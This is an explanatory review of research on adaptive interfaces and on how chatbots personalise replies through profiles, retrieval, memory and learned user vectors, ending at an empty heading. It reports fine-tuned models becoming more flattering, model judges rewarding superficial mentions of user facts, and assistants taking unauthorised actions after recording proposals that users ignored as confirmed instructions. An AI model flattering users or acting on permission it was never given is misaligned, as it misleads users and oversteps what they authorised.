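Suppose Ana has learned where a command is and can reach it in 1.2 seconds without reading the menu. The program then moves the command to the top, where it would take 1 second to reach. The first time, she goes to the old place, doesn't find it and has to search, which takes 2.5 seconds. She has lost 1.3 seconds and will save 0.2 seconds on each later use, so she needs seven more uses to save time overall. If the program moves the command again before then, she may never benefit, even if every move brings it closer.

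This would explain why the earlier experiments reviewed in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) disagreed. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989), 63 people used both a menu that kept its most frequently chosen items at the top and one with a fixed order. They performed worse with the changing menu, found it disorienting and strongly preferred the fixed one. But in a 1985 experiment by Greenberg and Witten, people found names in a telephone directory faster when the menus adapted. That directory had more than a thousand entries, too many for people to have learned their positions. In a 1994 study by Sears and Shneiderman, menus that had a separate top section and changed at most once per session also did well.

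To avoid disrupting the positions users have learned, a program can leave every command where it is and put a copy somewhere else. Gajos and colleagues compared this design with two others in Word. One version copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar. Another moved useful buttons out of pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, which shifted the buttons already there. A third highlighted useful buttons in magenta. Twenty-six people used all three, and the normal layout, to complete flowcharts, edit tables of quotations and design posters. They preferred the copies, though the times were too variable to show any clear advantage. Eight researchers then did a simpler task, finding one button after another. They were significantly faster with the copies than with the normal layout. The gain from moving buttons was less certain, although in theory this design should have saved the most work.

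### Accuracy and predictability

A simple rule, such as showing the last eight buttons used, is easy to understand. A machine-learning method may guess better what people need, but they may not be able to predict what it will show. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) tested whether predictability or accuracy matters more. Twenty-three people looked for buttons in a version of Word with an extra toolbar that held copies of eight buttons. The toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time, and showed either the most recently used buttons or a selection that changed at random.

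| | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | Random | Most recently used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time for the task (seconds) | 197 | 177 | 186 | 188 |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 71% | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

Greater accuracy reduced the time people took by 10%. Greater predictability didn't save time, but it increased people's sense of control about as much as greater accuracy did. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and for how much people used the toolbar.

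Accuracy helped partly because it made people more willing to look at the toolbar. Each time Ana needs a button, she faces a version of Horvitz's decision, which is whether to check the toolbar first. If checking takes half a second and finding the button there saves 1.5 seconds, checking is worthwhile when the chance of finding it is above one in three. If the button has often been missing, she may stop checking and miss it when it is there.

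A predictable toolbar could help by letting users know when to check it. Eye-tracking suggested this happened to some extent. People looked at the toolbar without finding their button 34% of the time when it followed the simple rule and 41% when it was random. But the eye-tracking data come from only 16 people, and each task lasted no more than about five minutes. Someone who used the toolbar for months might learn to exploit the rule better.

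### User models that people can inspect

In the debate, Shneiderman particularly praised Maes's recommendation to "make the user model available to the user." He said most work on agents didn't do this. The adaptive menus in Microsoft Office 2000 didn't either. As Findlater and McGrenere describe them, users could turn the menus off or erase the data the program had recorded, but couldn't see or correct it.

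Judy Kay of the University of Sydney has worked on user models that people can examine, which she calls scrutable. In *Human Computer Interaction*, from the research consortium ERCIM, she explains that the interface can show what the system has recorded about someone and why, by listing its sources and how it interpreted them. Suppose a news service has recorded that Ana is interested in cycling. If she can see that this comes from three articles about a road closure, she can tell that it rests on a misinterpretation of her reading, which the entry alone wouldn't show. In *Learner Control* (2000), Kay describes a similar trend in teaching software towards giving students control over the system's model of what they know.

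Letting people edit a system's model of them doesn't always improve it. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) let people view and edit the interest profiles that a news system used to choose articles. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, this made the results worse. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Explicit vs. implicit data for news personalization* (2007), every objective measure was lower on average, including the quality of the recommendations and of the information people collected. Participants still liked the control and trusted the system more. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky studied another editable news system and also advised caution.

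One possible reason is that people can see that an entry is wrong but not how removing it will affect the recommendations. Corrections did help in the email experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, where people had a clear goal and immediately saw the effect of each change.

Many people never use such controls. Findlater and McGrenere cite a study by Mackay of Unix users, who customised very little because it took time, was difficult or didn't interest them. They also cite a field study by McGrenere and others in which most participants did customise Word when it was easy. In their own experiment, 22 of 27 people customised properly, but they had a break set aside for it and a chance of an extra $10 for working fast. Gajos and colleagues report that even people who have customised an interface often don't do it again when their work changes. These findings concern menus and toolbars. Few people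 use the controls on recommenders, and people may open a profile to check what a system has stored about them even less often than they customise menus.

A program could suggest a change and let the user decide. Findlater and McGrenere recommend trying this and cite an earlier spreadsheet study in which such suggestions could motivate people to adapt their interface.

### Software that people use every day

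The differences in speed would be tiny in ordinary work. With the adaptive menu, people took about an eighth of a second longer per selection than with the ideal fixed menu. The administrator whose work supplied the test sequence made 1,387 menu selections in 20 weeks, so the same delay would have added up to about three minutes. She might have lost more time than the students, because she had used Word for more than a decade and they had no old habits to unlearn. Even so, frustration is probably a better reason than lost time to dislike such menus.

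The experiments support leaving familiar controls in place and putting suggestions in a separate area, at least for things people return to often. They are weaker evidence about Ana's film service. She opens the same menu command hundreds of times but usually watches a film once, so she has little reason to remember where the film was. The row of programmes she hasn't finished is more like a menu, and moving it could annoy her in the same way.

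None of these laboratory studies lasted more than about two hours per person, so they can't show whether people get used to an interface that keeps changing. The field study of Word followed people for longer, but as Gajos and colleagues point out, the version people customised was also much simpler than the adaptive one. That may be why its users preferred it.

Mistakes in the toolbar studies also did little harm. A wrong guess wasted only a glance, so a toolbar that was right 70% of the time was useful. Suppose a program instead sent replies to Ana's emails without asking her. If a correct reply gained her 0.1, because she could have written it quickly herself, and a wrong one lost her 0.9, the program would need to be more than 90% sure a reply was correct before sending it.

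## How do language models adapt to a person, and do people prefer the result?

A company's software can adapt a chatbot to a user by giving the model a profile the user wrote, passages from their old chats, or notes the system wrote about them. Researchers have also tried giving the model a set of numbers learned from which replies the user chose in the past.

### A written profile in the prompt

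The simplest way to personalise a model through its prompt is to include a short profile, such as "Ana is a nurse, doesn't eat meat and likes short answers." These details change the probability that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so some replies become more likely and others less.

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented example of two people who ask about gene editing. A bioethicist gets clinical results and a discussion of the risks to future generations, while a member of the general public gets a comparison with an eraser that corrects mistakes in a recipe. The example also shows a weakness of short profiles. If the model knows only someone's job, it has to rely on what it has learned about people with that job, and this bioethicist might have preferred the simpler explanation.

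A profile works from the first conversation, and Ana can read and correct it. But she can include only the preferences she is aware of and can put into words, and the model has to process the profile again for every reply.

### Retrieval from past conversations

Ana's old chats contain far more information than a profile does, but most of it is irrelevant to her next question. Retrieval means searching stored text for passages that may help and adding them to the context. In one common method, the software computes a vector for each passage so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then computes a vector for Ana's new message and picks the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the message and gives rare words more weight.

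Similar text isn't always useful, though. If Ana asks what to cook for her sister's birthday, an old chat about her sister's birthday present will look like a good match. An earlier remark that her oven is broken has little in common with the question but should change what the model suggests.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested how well different methods judge whether a fact about a user should affect the reply to a request. Three people judged each of 3,969 pairs of requests and facts, and the researchers compared each method with the majority view. BM25 had an F1 score of 0.24 and vector similarity 0.38. Five language models that considered each pair directly scored between 0.43 and 0.52, which is better but still poor.

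*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that retrieval depends on the quality of the search and can do little for someone with few stored conversations (the cold-start problem).

In some newer systems, the model runs the searches itself. Google gives the example of a user who asks Gemini for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the trip, then searches for past restaurant reservations to infer what the user likes, and bases its suggestions on both.

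### Memory entries that the system writes

A system can also write and store notes during or after a conversation. In the original version of ChatGPT's memory, the model could send a sentence such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" to a storage tool. The software kept these sentences separate from the chats and used them in new conversations.

Retrieval brings back Ana's own words, but a memory entry contains the system's interpretation of them. If she asks for a vegan recipe because a friend is visiting, the system might write "User is vegan", and next month the model will read that entry without the sentence about the friend. But entries are much shorter than the conversations they came from, and Ana can check a list of them more easily than a year of chats.

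### Learned user vectors

Profiles, passages and notes are text that a person can read. A learned user vector is a list of numbers that the system works out from the user's choices, much as a film recommendation service does. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method in the largest experiment described here.

It is a form of preference fine-tuning, so the training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, x, where a person preferred reply y₁ to reply y₂. Let π₀ be the probability that the original model gives to a reply, and π the probability that the new model gives to it for user u. The training program first calculates how far the new model has moved towards the preferred reply and away from the other:

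m(u) = log [π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − log [π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

It then makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −α log σ(β · m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(β · m(u₀))

As before, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). Before training, the two models are the same, so m(u) is 0 and σ(m(u)) is 0.5. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the reply Ana preferred and halves the probability of the other. Then m(u) is log 4 and σ(m(u)) is 0.8, so −log σ(m(u)) falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The constant β controls how far the new model may move from the original.

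The second half of the loss applies the same calculation to u₀, the vector for a generic user, and α sets how much Ana's vector counts compared with the generic one. A new user who has made no choices gets the generic vector, just as a new subscriber in matrix factorisation gets predictions based on averages.

The user's vector is a weighted mix of components that all users share:

eᵤ = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

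Training learns the components, V₁ to V_K, from everyone's choices, and each user has their own weights. If V₁ happened to make replies shorter and V₂ made them friendlier, Ana might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and her neighbour 0.2 and 0.8. Similarly, in matrix factorisation, Ana's row of predicted ratings is a weighted mix of a few rows shared by all users.

Sharing the components greatly reduces what the system has to learn about each person. In PRISM-X, eᵤ takes the place of ten tokens at the start of the prompt. The model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so a separate vector for Ana would require learning about 41,000 numbers. With ten shared components, the system has to learn only her ten weights. But unlike a predicted rating, the vector then passes through the whole language model, so doubling one of Ana's weights won't necessarily double its effect on the reply.

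Other researchers factor the reward, a prediction of how much a person will like a reply. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposes PReF, a method in which each reply has a score on several shared scales and each user has a weight for each scale. If a reply scores 2 on one scale and 1 on another, and Ana's weights for them are 1 and 0.5, her predicted reward is (2 × 1) + (1 × 0.5) = 2.5. *CoPL* (Collaborative Preference Learning, 2025) also draws on collaborative filtering, using versions that treat users and items as a network.

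Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a single reward model for everyone and with a separate model for each user. With fewer than ten answers from a user, PReF predicted that user's choices 10–15% better than the single model. The separate models did badly because they couldn't learn from other people.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The large chatbots personalise with text, usually in several of these forms at once. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in October 2026, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT searches them only when more context seems likely to help. It can also use stored information to improve a web search, for example by adding the user's diet to a search for restaurants.

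The ways ChatGPT and Claude store memories have changed in opposite directions. ChatGPT began with a list of separate entries, and its improved version keeps updating a broader summary instead. Claude used to summarize a user's chats every 24 hours. According to Anthropic, it now saves separate topics during a conversation, so a changed deadline is available in the next chat. Paying users can also have Claude search their old conversations, and each of their projects has its own memory.

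Claude's settings page is meant to show everything in its memory, but OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may leave out things ChatGPT can still use. OpenAI also says that the sources displayed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. With either chatbot, deleting a conversation can leave behind a memory that came from it. Claude never saves some kinds of information, such as immigration status and financial account numbers, even if the user asks.

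Gemini can search much more if users connect it to their other Google apps. Gemini 3 can read a million tokens at once, but Google says that one person's emails and photos are often many times larger than this limit, so the software selects and condenses what seems relevant. Users have to switch the feature on, and in August 2026 Google's *Personal Intelligence* page listed it as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

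Google has also published a list of mistakes that Gemini makes with personal data. Someone who likes coffee shops may ask for help planning a trip to Australia and get a tour of coffee shops. Someone who bought heavy metal tickets for a brother may get suggestions for heavy metal concerts. If a user says "I don't usually eat steak", Gemini may still suggest a steakhouse a week later.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives scores that OpenAI published from its own tests, which involve no real users. From 2025 to 2026, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and success at following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. The new system still failed to follow the preference in nearly three tests out of ten.

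### What ChatGPT wrote about 65 people

In March 2026, Google launched a tool for moving memories from other chatbots into Gemini. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) describes the demonstration, in which a user pastes in a long text that another chatbot compiled from months of chats. Gaertner argues that companies advertise memory as a way of being known, but that such a log contains more of the system's interpretations than of people's actual words.

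Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined how closely ChatGPT's memory entries match what people said. Eighty regular ChatGPT users donated copies of their data, which they had a right to obtain under European data protection law. The data included 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

Users asked ChatGPT to remember something in only 84 cases, or 4%. The system created the other 96% on its own. The researchers identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "add to memory". The terms they list are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests, though it would have had to miss a great many to change the conclusion.

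The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the entries by content, and checked samples by hand. They classed 52% as containing psychological information. Most of these weren't very intimate, because the category includes any wish, preference or goal, and 73% of the psychological entries recorded one. Others were more revealing, such as one about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family. About 7% of all entries contained data that the law treats as especially sensitive, and 35% of the users had health information in their memory. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT wouldn't store such information unless asked.

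The study also reports that 84% of memories were grounded in what users had said. This figure is the average share of words in an entry that also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. Shared words don't guarantee the same meaning, and because earlier memories count, one wrong entry can make the next seem grounded.

A better measure is whether each entry followed from the user's history, as judged by GPT-4o. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported, though it is probably true. Some entries rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. So Gaertner's description fits a minority of entries, though nobody asked the users whether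 the entries were right. The study also covers only the separate entries that ChatGPT saved during conversations, which OpenAI has since been replacing with the broader summary.

### The PRISM-X experiment

An accurate memory is useful only if it leads to better replies. Kirk and colleagues tested this with people who had taken part in PRISM, a project that collected the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries in 2023. The PRISM participants had described how they wanted an AI system to behave, talked to various language models, and rated the replies, giving about 46 ratings each on average.

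Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as its maker Meta released it;
- the same model after fine-tuning on everyone's PRISM preferences pooled together;
- the same model after fine-tuning with a learned vector for each person;
- a Llama model with a written profile of the person in its prompt.

Participants didn't know which model was which. They held four conversations with each model: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. They began by sending the same message to all four models and choosing the best reply. After talking to each model for a while, they ranked and rated the models and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

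| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with the generic model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Fine-tuning on people's preferences raised ratings, but three-quarters of the gain came from data pooled across people. Learning about the individual added only 1.46 points out of 100. This difference was statistically significant, but the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly in the final rankings.

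The pooled model reflects what people like in general, much as a list of popular titles does in a recommender experiment. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing Netflix's personalised recommendations with such a list would reduce engagement by 12%. Ratings and engagement aren't comparable, but the small gain in PRISM-X suggests that people agree more about what makes a good reply than about what to watch.

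Another possible explanation, from Kirk and colleagues, is that the pooled model already adapts to people through their questions. If people who ask about religion tend to like one style and people who ask about programming another, the model can learn to match style to topic without knowing who is writing. Forty-six ratings may also be too few to learn much about one person. The replies people rated in 2023 were also limited to 50 words, which left little room for differences in structure or depth.

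People's behavior poorly predicted which model they said they liked best. The model they spoke to first or wrote to most was their stated favorite in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. A company that infers Ana's preferences from the length of her chats instead of asking her may therefore misjudge them.

### Longer replies and weak prompts

People tended to choose longer replies. Each additional 100 characters in the first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. First replies averaged 306 characters for the generic model, 262 for the prompted model, and about 355 for the two fine-tuned models.

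We can use these figures to estimate roughly the effect of length alone. Responses 44 characters shorter would give the prompted model about 0.82 times the generic model's odds of being chosen, close to the measured 0.80, so the poor result for personalised prompts may have had little to do with personalisation. Responses 49 characters longer would give the fine-tuned models about 1.25 times the generic model's odds, compared with the measured 1.31 for pooled and 1.46 for individual fine-tuning. Length could therefore account for most of the advantage of pooled fine-tuning but only about half that of individual fine-tuning.

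The researchers' own statistical adjustment for length supports the same conclusion. It weakened all the differences, but individual fine-tuning kept a significant advantage over the generic model. The fine-tuned models were also more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. People rated both traits higher, though these traits may not be good for them in the long run.

The type of profile seems to have mattered too. For some participants, the model's prompt contained only facts such as their age, gender and employment. For others, it also summarised their stated preferences, earlier conversations and ratings. Replies averaged a rating of 52 with the demographic prompts and 59 with the fuller ones. The generic model also scored about 59, so adding only demographic facts apparently made replies worse, and adding the fuller profile didn't improve them.

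This result doesn't show that memory is useless in commercial chatbots. The generic and fine-tuned models had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and half the participants in the prompting group used a version with 70 billion. Kirk and colleagues didn't try to optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. Their prompts also included the same profile for every question, whereas current chatbots try to select what is relevant. The experiment does show that a small model can use ten learned vectors better than several hundred words about the same person.

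### Do stated preferences last?

The individual vectors were two years old when participants tested them, and in that time the share of participants who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when the researchers showed people what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. Just under half made changes, most of them small. The only type of preference that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8%.

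This suggests that a general profile won't go out of date quickly, but the test was easy to pass because people saw their earlier statement and only had to agree with it. Amershi's machine learning experts, who labeled the same web pages again, changed nearly a fifth of their labels within four weeks. Someone may agree for years that replies should be "honest and concise" while changing their mind about which replies fit that description.

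Participants also rated how acceptable they found different kinds of personalisation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Methods that use deliberate input, such as ratings and written preferences, averaged 74.2, while methods that infer things about the user averaged 52.5. Participants found the use of chat history useful but felt that it gave them less control. By this standard, people would prefer a memory based on deliberate input to one that writes 96% of its entries without a request.

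### Simulated users

Experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model simulate the user. Kirk and colleagues list PReF and the method behind their own user vectors among the methods typically tested this way. To find out how well this works, they repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details and what the person had written about their values and preferences.

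When the simulated users held their own conversations, they got the overall order of the four models right but were much worse at predicting individual preferences. A simulated user's favourite model matched the real person's in 32.3% of trials. Always guessing the individually tuned model would probably have worked about as well, since real people chose it roughly a third of the time. When the simulated user instead ranked the models after reading the real person's four conversations, its favourite matched in 40.1% of trials. People aren't fully consistent either, but the favourite in their ratings matched the favourite in their rankings 68.8% of the time.

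A simulation can therefore show which model is better on average and still be of little use for testing personalisation. A test of personalisation has to measure whether Ana gets the reply she wants, and a simulator could get the averages right while ignoring everything individual about her.

The simulated users had other faults. Although the researchers had randomised the order of the models, simulated users ranked the first one best in 44.9% of trials and the last one best in only 7.2%. Real people slightly preferred the last position. The simulated users also preferred safe topics, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK or recent news. On a 10-point scale of how much users flattered and agreed with the model, real people averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. A method that works with such polite and predictable users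 may fail with people who write in fragments and change the subject.

### Where real conversations cause trouble

Zhang and colleagues looked for where personalisation fails. They divided the process into extracting facts about a user from old conversations, choosing the facts relevant to a new request, and using them in the reply. They compared three collections of artificial conversations with WildChat, a public collection of real ones.

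Language models made more mistakes when extracting facts from the real conversations than from artificial ones. Human annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts. In about half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised from too little evidence. For example, it concluded from a single request for a translation that someone was learning French. In another 16%, it confused the content of a task with the user's life. When one person asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant, the model recorded the applicant's "five years of marketing experience" as the user's own.

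These results look worse than those from the ChatGPT study, but the tasks were different. ChatGPT saved something after only about 9% of users' messages, while Zhang and colleagues had a model list everything a conversation expressed or implied about the user. A system that writes down less will probably make fewer mistakes.

Many of the errors were also easy to fix. The researchers trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements to flag doubtful facts, then had the language model revise them. In a test on 250 facts, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%.

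Choosing relevant facts was harder. The human judges thought that about 20% of the facts should affect the reply, but the language models selected 40–60%, and people considered more than 60% of those selections irrelevant. One small model labelled a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question because the explanation could be connected to "creative processes". This tendency would also explain Google's tour of coffee shops. Further training on human judgements raised the share of the small model's selections that people agreed with from 27% to 61%, higher than for any of the larger models without such training.

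In the final stage, the researchers gave the language models only facts that people had judged relevant. Human judges still rated 54.6% of the personalised replies as equal to or worse than generic ones. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both far more capable than the one in PRISM-X, but their personalised replies scored only slightly above the neutral point on average. Personalisation made the replies from two of the other models slightly worse.

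However, the three judges were paid annotators rating replies to other people, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Ana might be pleased that her chatbot remembered her broken oven, while a stranger would see only a recipe with an odd restriction. PRISM-X instead asked the people the models had been adapted for, but it used weaker models. A convincing test of today's chatbots would have users compare replies written with and without the chatbot's memory of them, and not tell them which is which.

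Language models are a poor substitute for these judges too. All five models rated the personalised replies higher than people did. Several rated replies higher for openly mentioning a fact about the user, for instance by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning", even if the rest of the reply was generic. This made almost no difference to people's ratings. The models that used such phrases most in their own replies also tended to reward them most when judging. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only five models, but a company that has a model grade its own personalised replies could end up training it to mention the user's interests more often without making the replies more useful.

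## Which assumptions of recommender research fail for free text?

The user vectors in PRISM-X show that at least one recommender method can work inside a language model. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, pictured personalised language models as branches of a single model, "analogous to recommender systems", with a vector for the user determining each branch. A year later, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, wrote the probability of the next word as:

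p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, U)

The words w₁ to wₜ₋₁ are the text so far, and U is the user. A sequence recommender predicts Ana's next film from her earlier ones in much the same way. But recommender methods also rely on assumptions about catalogues, logs and viewers, many of which don't hold for chatbots.

### Many people see the same item

Collaborative filtering depends on many people rating the same items, such as films, but chatbot replies rarely repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible replies of 200 tokens. Most are nonsense, but even if only two tokens made sense at each position, there would be about 10⁶⁰ replies. People may get identical answers to simple questions, but two people will almost never rate the same long reply. In a table of ratings with one column per reply, nearly every column would contain at most one rating.

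Nobody has rated a chatbot's reply before it is written, just as nobody has rated a new film, so the system has to learn how people's preferences depend on features such as length, tone or a vector computed from the text. If Ana enjoys a kind of dry humour that the features don't capture, other people's ratings can't help the system predict which replies she will like for that humour.

The system can still pool data from many people. PRISM-X did this with its ten shared components, and *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes using feedback from people with similar preferences as often helpful. But pooling helps only if people's preferences have something in common. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a method that learns which personas a user likes from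 choices between pairs. The paper includes a control in which users share no preference structure, to check that pooling does no worse than learning about each person separately.

### Weights for past choices stay manageable

With inverse propensity weighting, a service that shows a film on 1% of visits gives each response to it a weight of 100. The service can keep every weight at or below 100 by showing each candidate on at least 1% of visits.

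Suppose a company wants to use ratings of an old chatbot's replies to estimate how much people would like a new one. The weight for each reply is:

weight = Π π_new(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and both probabilities depend on the text before it. If the new model makes each token in a 200-token reply 5% more likely, the reply's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. One rating of this reply would count as much as about 17,000 ratings of replies that are equally likely under both models.

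That is an extreme case, because a model can't make every token more likely. Suppose instead that each token's ratio is equally likely to be 1.05 or 0.95. The average squared weight is then about 1.65. By a standard approximation, 10,000 ratings of the old model's replies would be about as informative as 6,000 ratings of the new model's. With ratios of 1.2 or 0.8, the average squared weight is about 2,550, and the 10,000 ratings would be about as informative as four. The correction may therefore work for a slight update, but not for a model that writes to Ana in a noticeably different style.

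Longer replies make the problem worse. *VESPO* (2026) describes whole-reply weights as impractical because their variance grows exponentially with length, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that on long tasks they can span several orders of magnitude. Both papers concern training a model on replies from an earlier version of itself. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, compare four ways to weight each token in such training. These are the weights for the reply in which every token is 5% likelier:

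| Ratios that determine a token's weight | Token 1 | Token 100 | Token 200 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All tokens in the reply, multiplied | 17,300 | 17,300 | 17,300 | Correct on average, but extremely variable |
| That token only | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Stable, but ignores changes in the earlier text |
| Geometric mean for the reply | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | More stable, but no longer an exact correction |
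| All tokens so far, multiplied | 1.05 | 132 | 17,300 | Correct on average in theory, and less variable than the first |

The researchers recommend the last method, with limits on the weights, and it got the best average results in their tests on mathematics problems. But a program can check as many new mathematical answers as the company likes, while only Ana can judge whether a reply suits her.

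Research on large catalogues suggests another remedy, which is to calculate weights for features of items instead of individual items. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) proposes this because, in its experiments, the error of ordinary inverse propensity weighting grew more than 300-fold when the number of items rose from 10 to 5,000 and the amount of data stayed the same. Suppose the old chatbot gives short replies 20% of the time and the new one 80%. Every short reply gets a weight of 80/20, or 4, and every long one 20/80, or 0.25, whatever the wording. If people liked 70% of the old chatbot's short replies and 40% of its long ones, the estimate for the new chatbot is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%, or 64%.

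This works only if the features account for the whole effect of a reply. If the new model shortens replies by leaving out useful steps, and people like only 50% of the short replies, the true figure is 48%. Adding features reduces this kind of error but makes the weights more variable again. Saito and Joachims found that leaving out less relevant features can make the estimate more accurate overall. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposes learning the features from the log. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (Shimizu and Forastiere, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need the features to account for the whole effect.

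*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to text. Its system picks one of 1,000 prompts for a language model to use in writing a film description for a particular user. The learning method treats the response to one description as evidence about similar descriptions, including those from other prompts. With 50,000 records, it improved the descriptions about five times as much as other methods did on average. However, the responses came from a program trained on film ratings, so real people might respond differently.

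A company can also avoid the problem with a live experiment that gives each user a 50% chance of getting each model, so that no weight is above 2. But this requires running both models.

### The log records what the user did

A film service may misinterpret why Ana watched something, but its log still shows that she watched it, and engineers can reinterpret the log later. A chatbot's memory may contain only an interpretation. *MemTrace* (2026) gives an example from the memory program Mem0. Mem0 correctly recorded that a user had opened a car maintenance shop, but later replaced this with a note about opening "a shop which was a dream", which no longer mentioned cars.

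An assistant with memory can also mistake its own suggestion for a fact about the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 invented scenarios. In one, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user either accepts or moves on, and weeks later a sales pitch arrives. The assistant should decline it without asking only if the user accepted the offer.

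The researchers tested two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two language models. When the assistants stored a proposal that the user had ignored, 86–100% of the memory entries presented it as confirmed information or a fact about the user. The assistants acted correctly in both versions of a scenario only 6–21% of the time. Recommenders also learn from behaviour they have influenced, but Ana at least has to click on something, whereas an assistant with memory can treat its own proposal as her instruction even though she ignored it.

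In a separate test, even models that could read the full conversation were right in both versions at most 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues then added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and when it applies, along with a check before important actions. With one memory system, these additions raised the success rate from 17% to 36% for one model and from 21% to 51% for another. Unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% for the first model and from 44% to 8% for the second. Real conversations are less clear-cut, though. In the WildChat collection, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up another 24%.

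Some designers limit what a system can record, or label the source of each entry. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes GAIA, a system that treats users' own statements as evidence and excludes the assistant's claims. The memory system in *Reglos* (2026) labels each entry as the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said, and links it to the original messages. These precautions matter because mistakes in memory can last. In experiments reported in *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), errors introduced through memory had longer-lasting effects than those introduced through users' questions.

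### Someone else made the content

A video service can recommend a video that promotes a diet, but it can't rewrite the video to answer Ana's doubts. Dash and colleagues write that platforms typically mediate between creators and consumers, while chatbots can craft arguments and frame choices themselves. So a chatbot's possible influence isn't limited to what other people have already made.

Gauthier and colleagues could compare the posts X's algorithm chose with those in a chronological feed, but a chatbot's answer has no chronological version. Counting topics or sources would also miss a lot, because two replies can cover the same subject but emphasise or leave out different things.

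One solution is to ask the same question with different memories. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five language models this way on 100 everyday decisions. Twenty of these, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, depend on the user's own priorities. With neutral memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. When the memory also included "Prefers short, simple answers", they did so in 3–38% of answers, depending on the model.

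Any reply also selects facts and puts them in some order. Recommender researchers' findings about the effects of position on a screen may therefore apply to the order of options in a reply, but their experiments didn't test this.

### A preference carries over to the next choice

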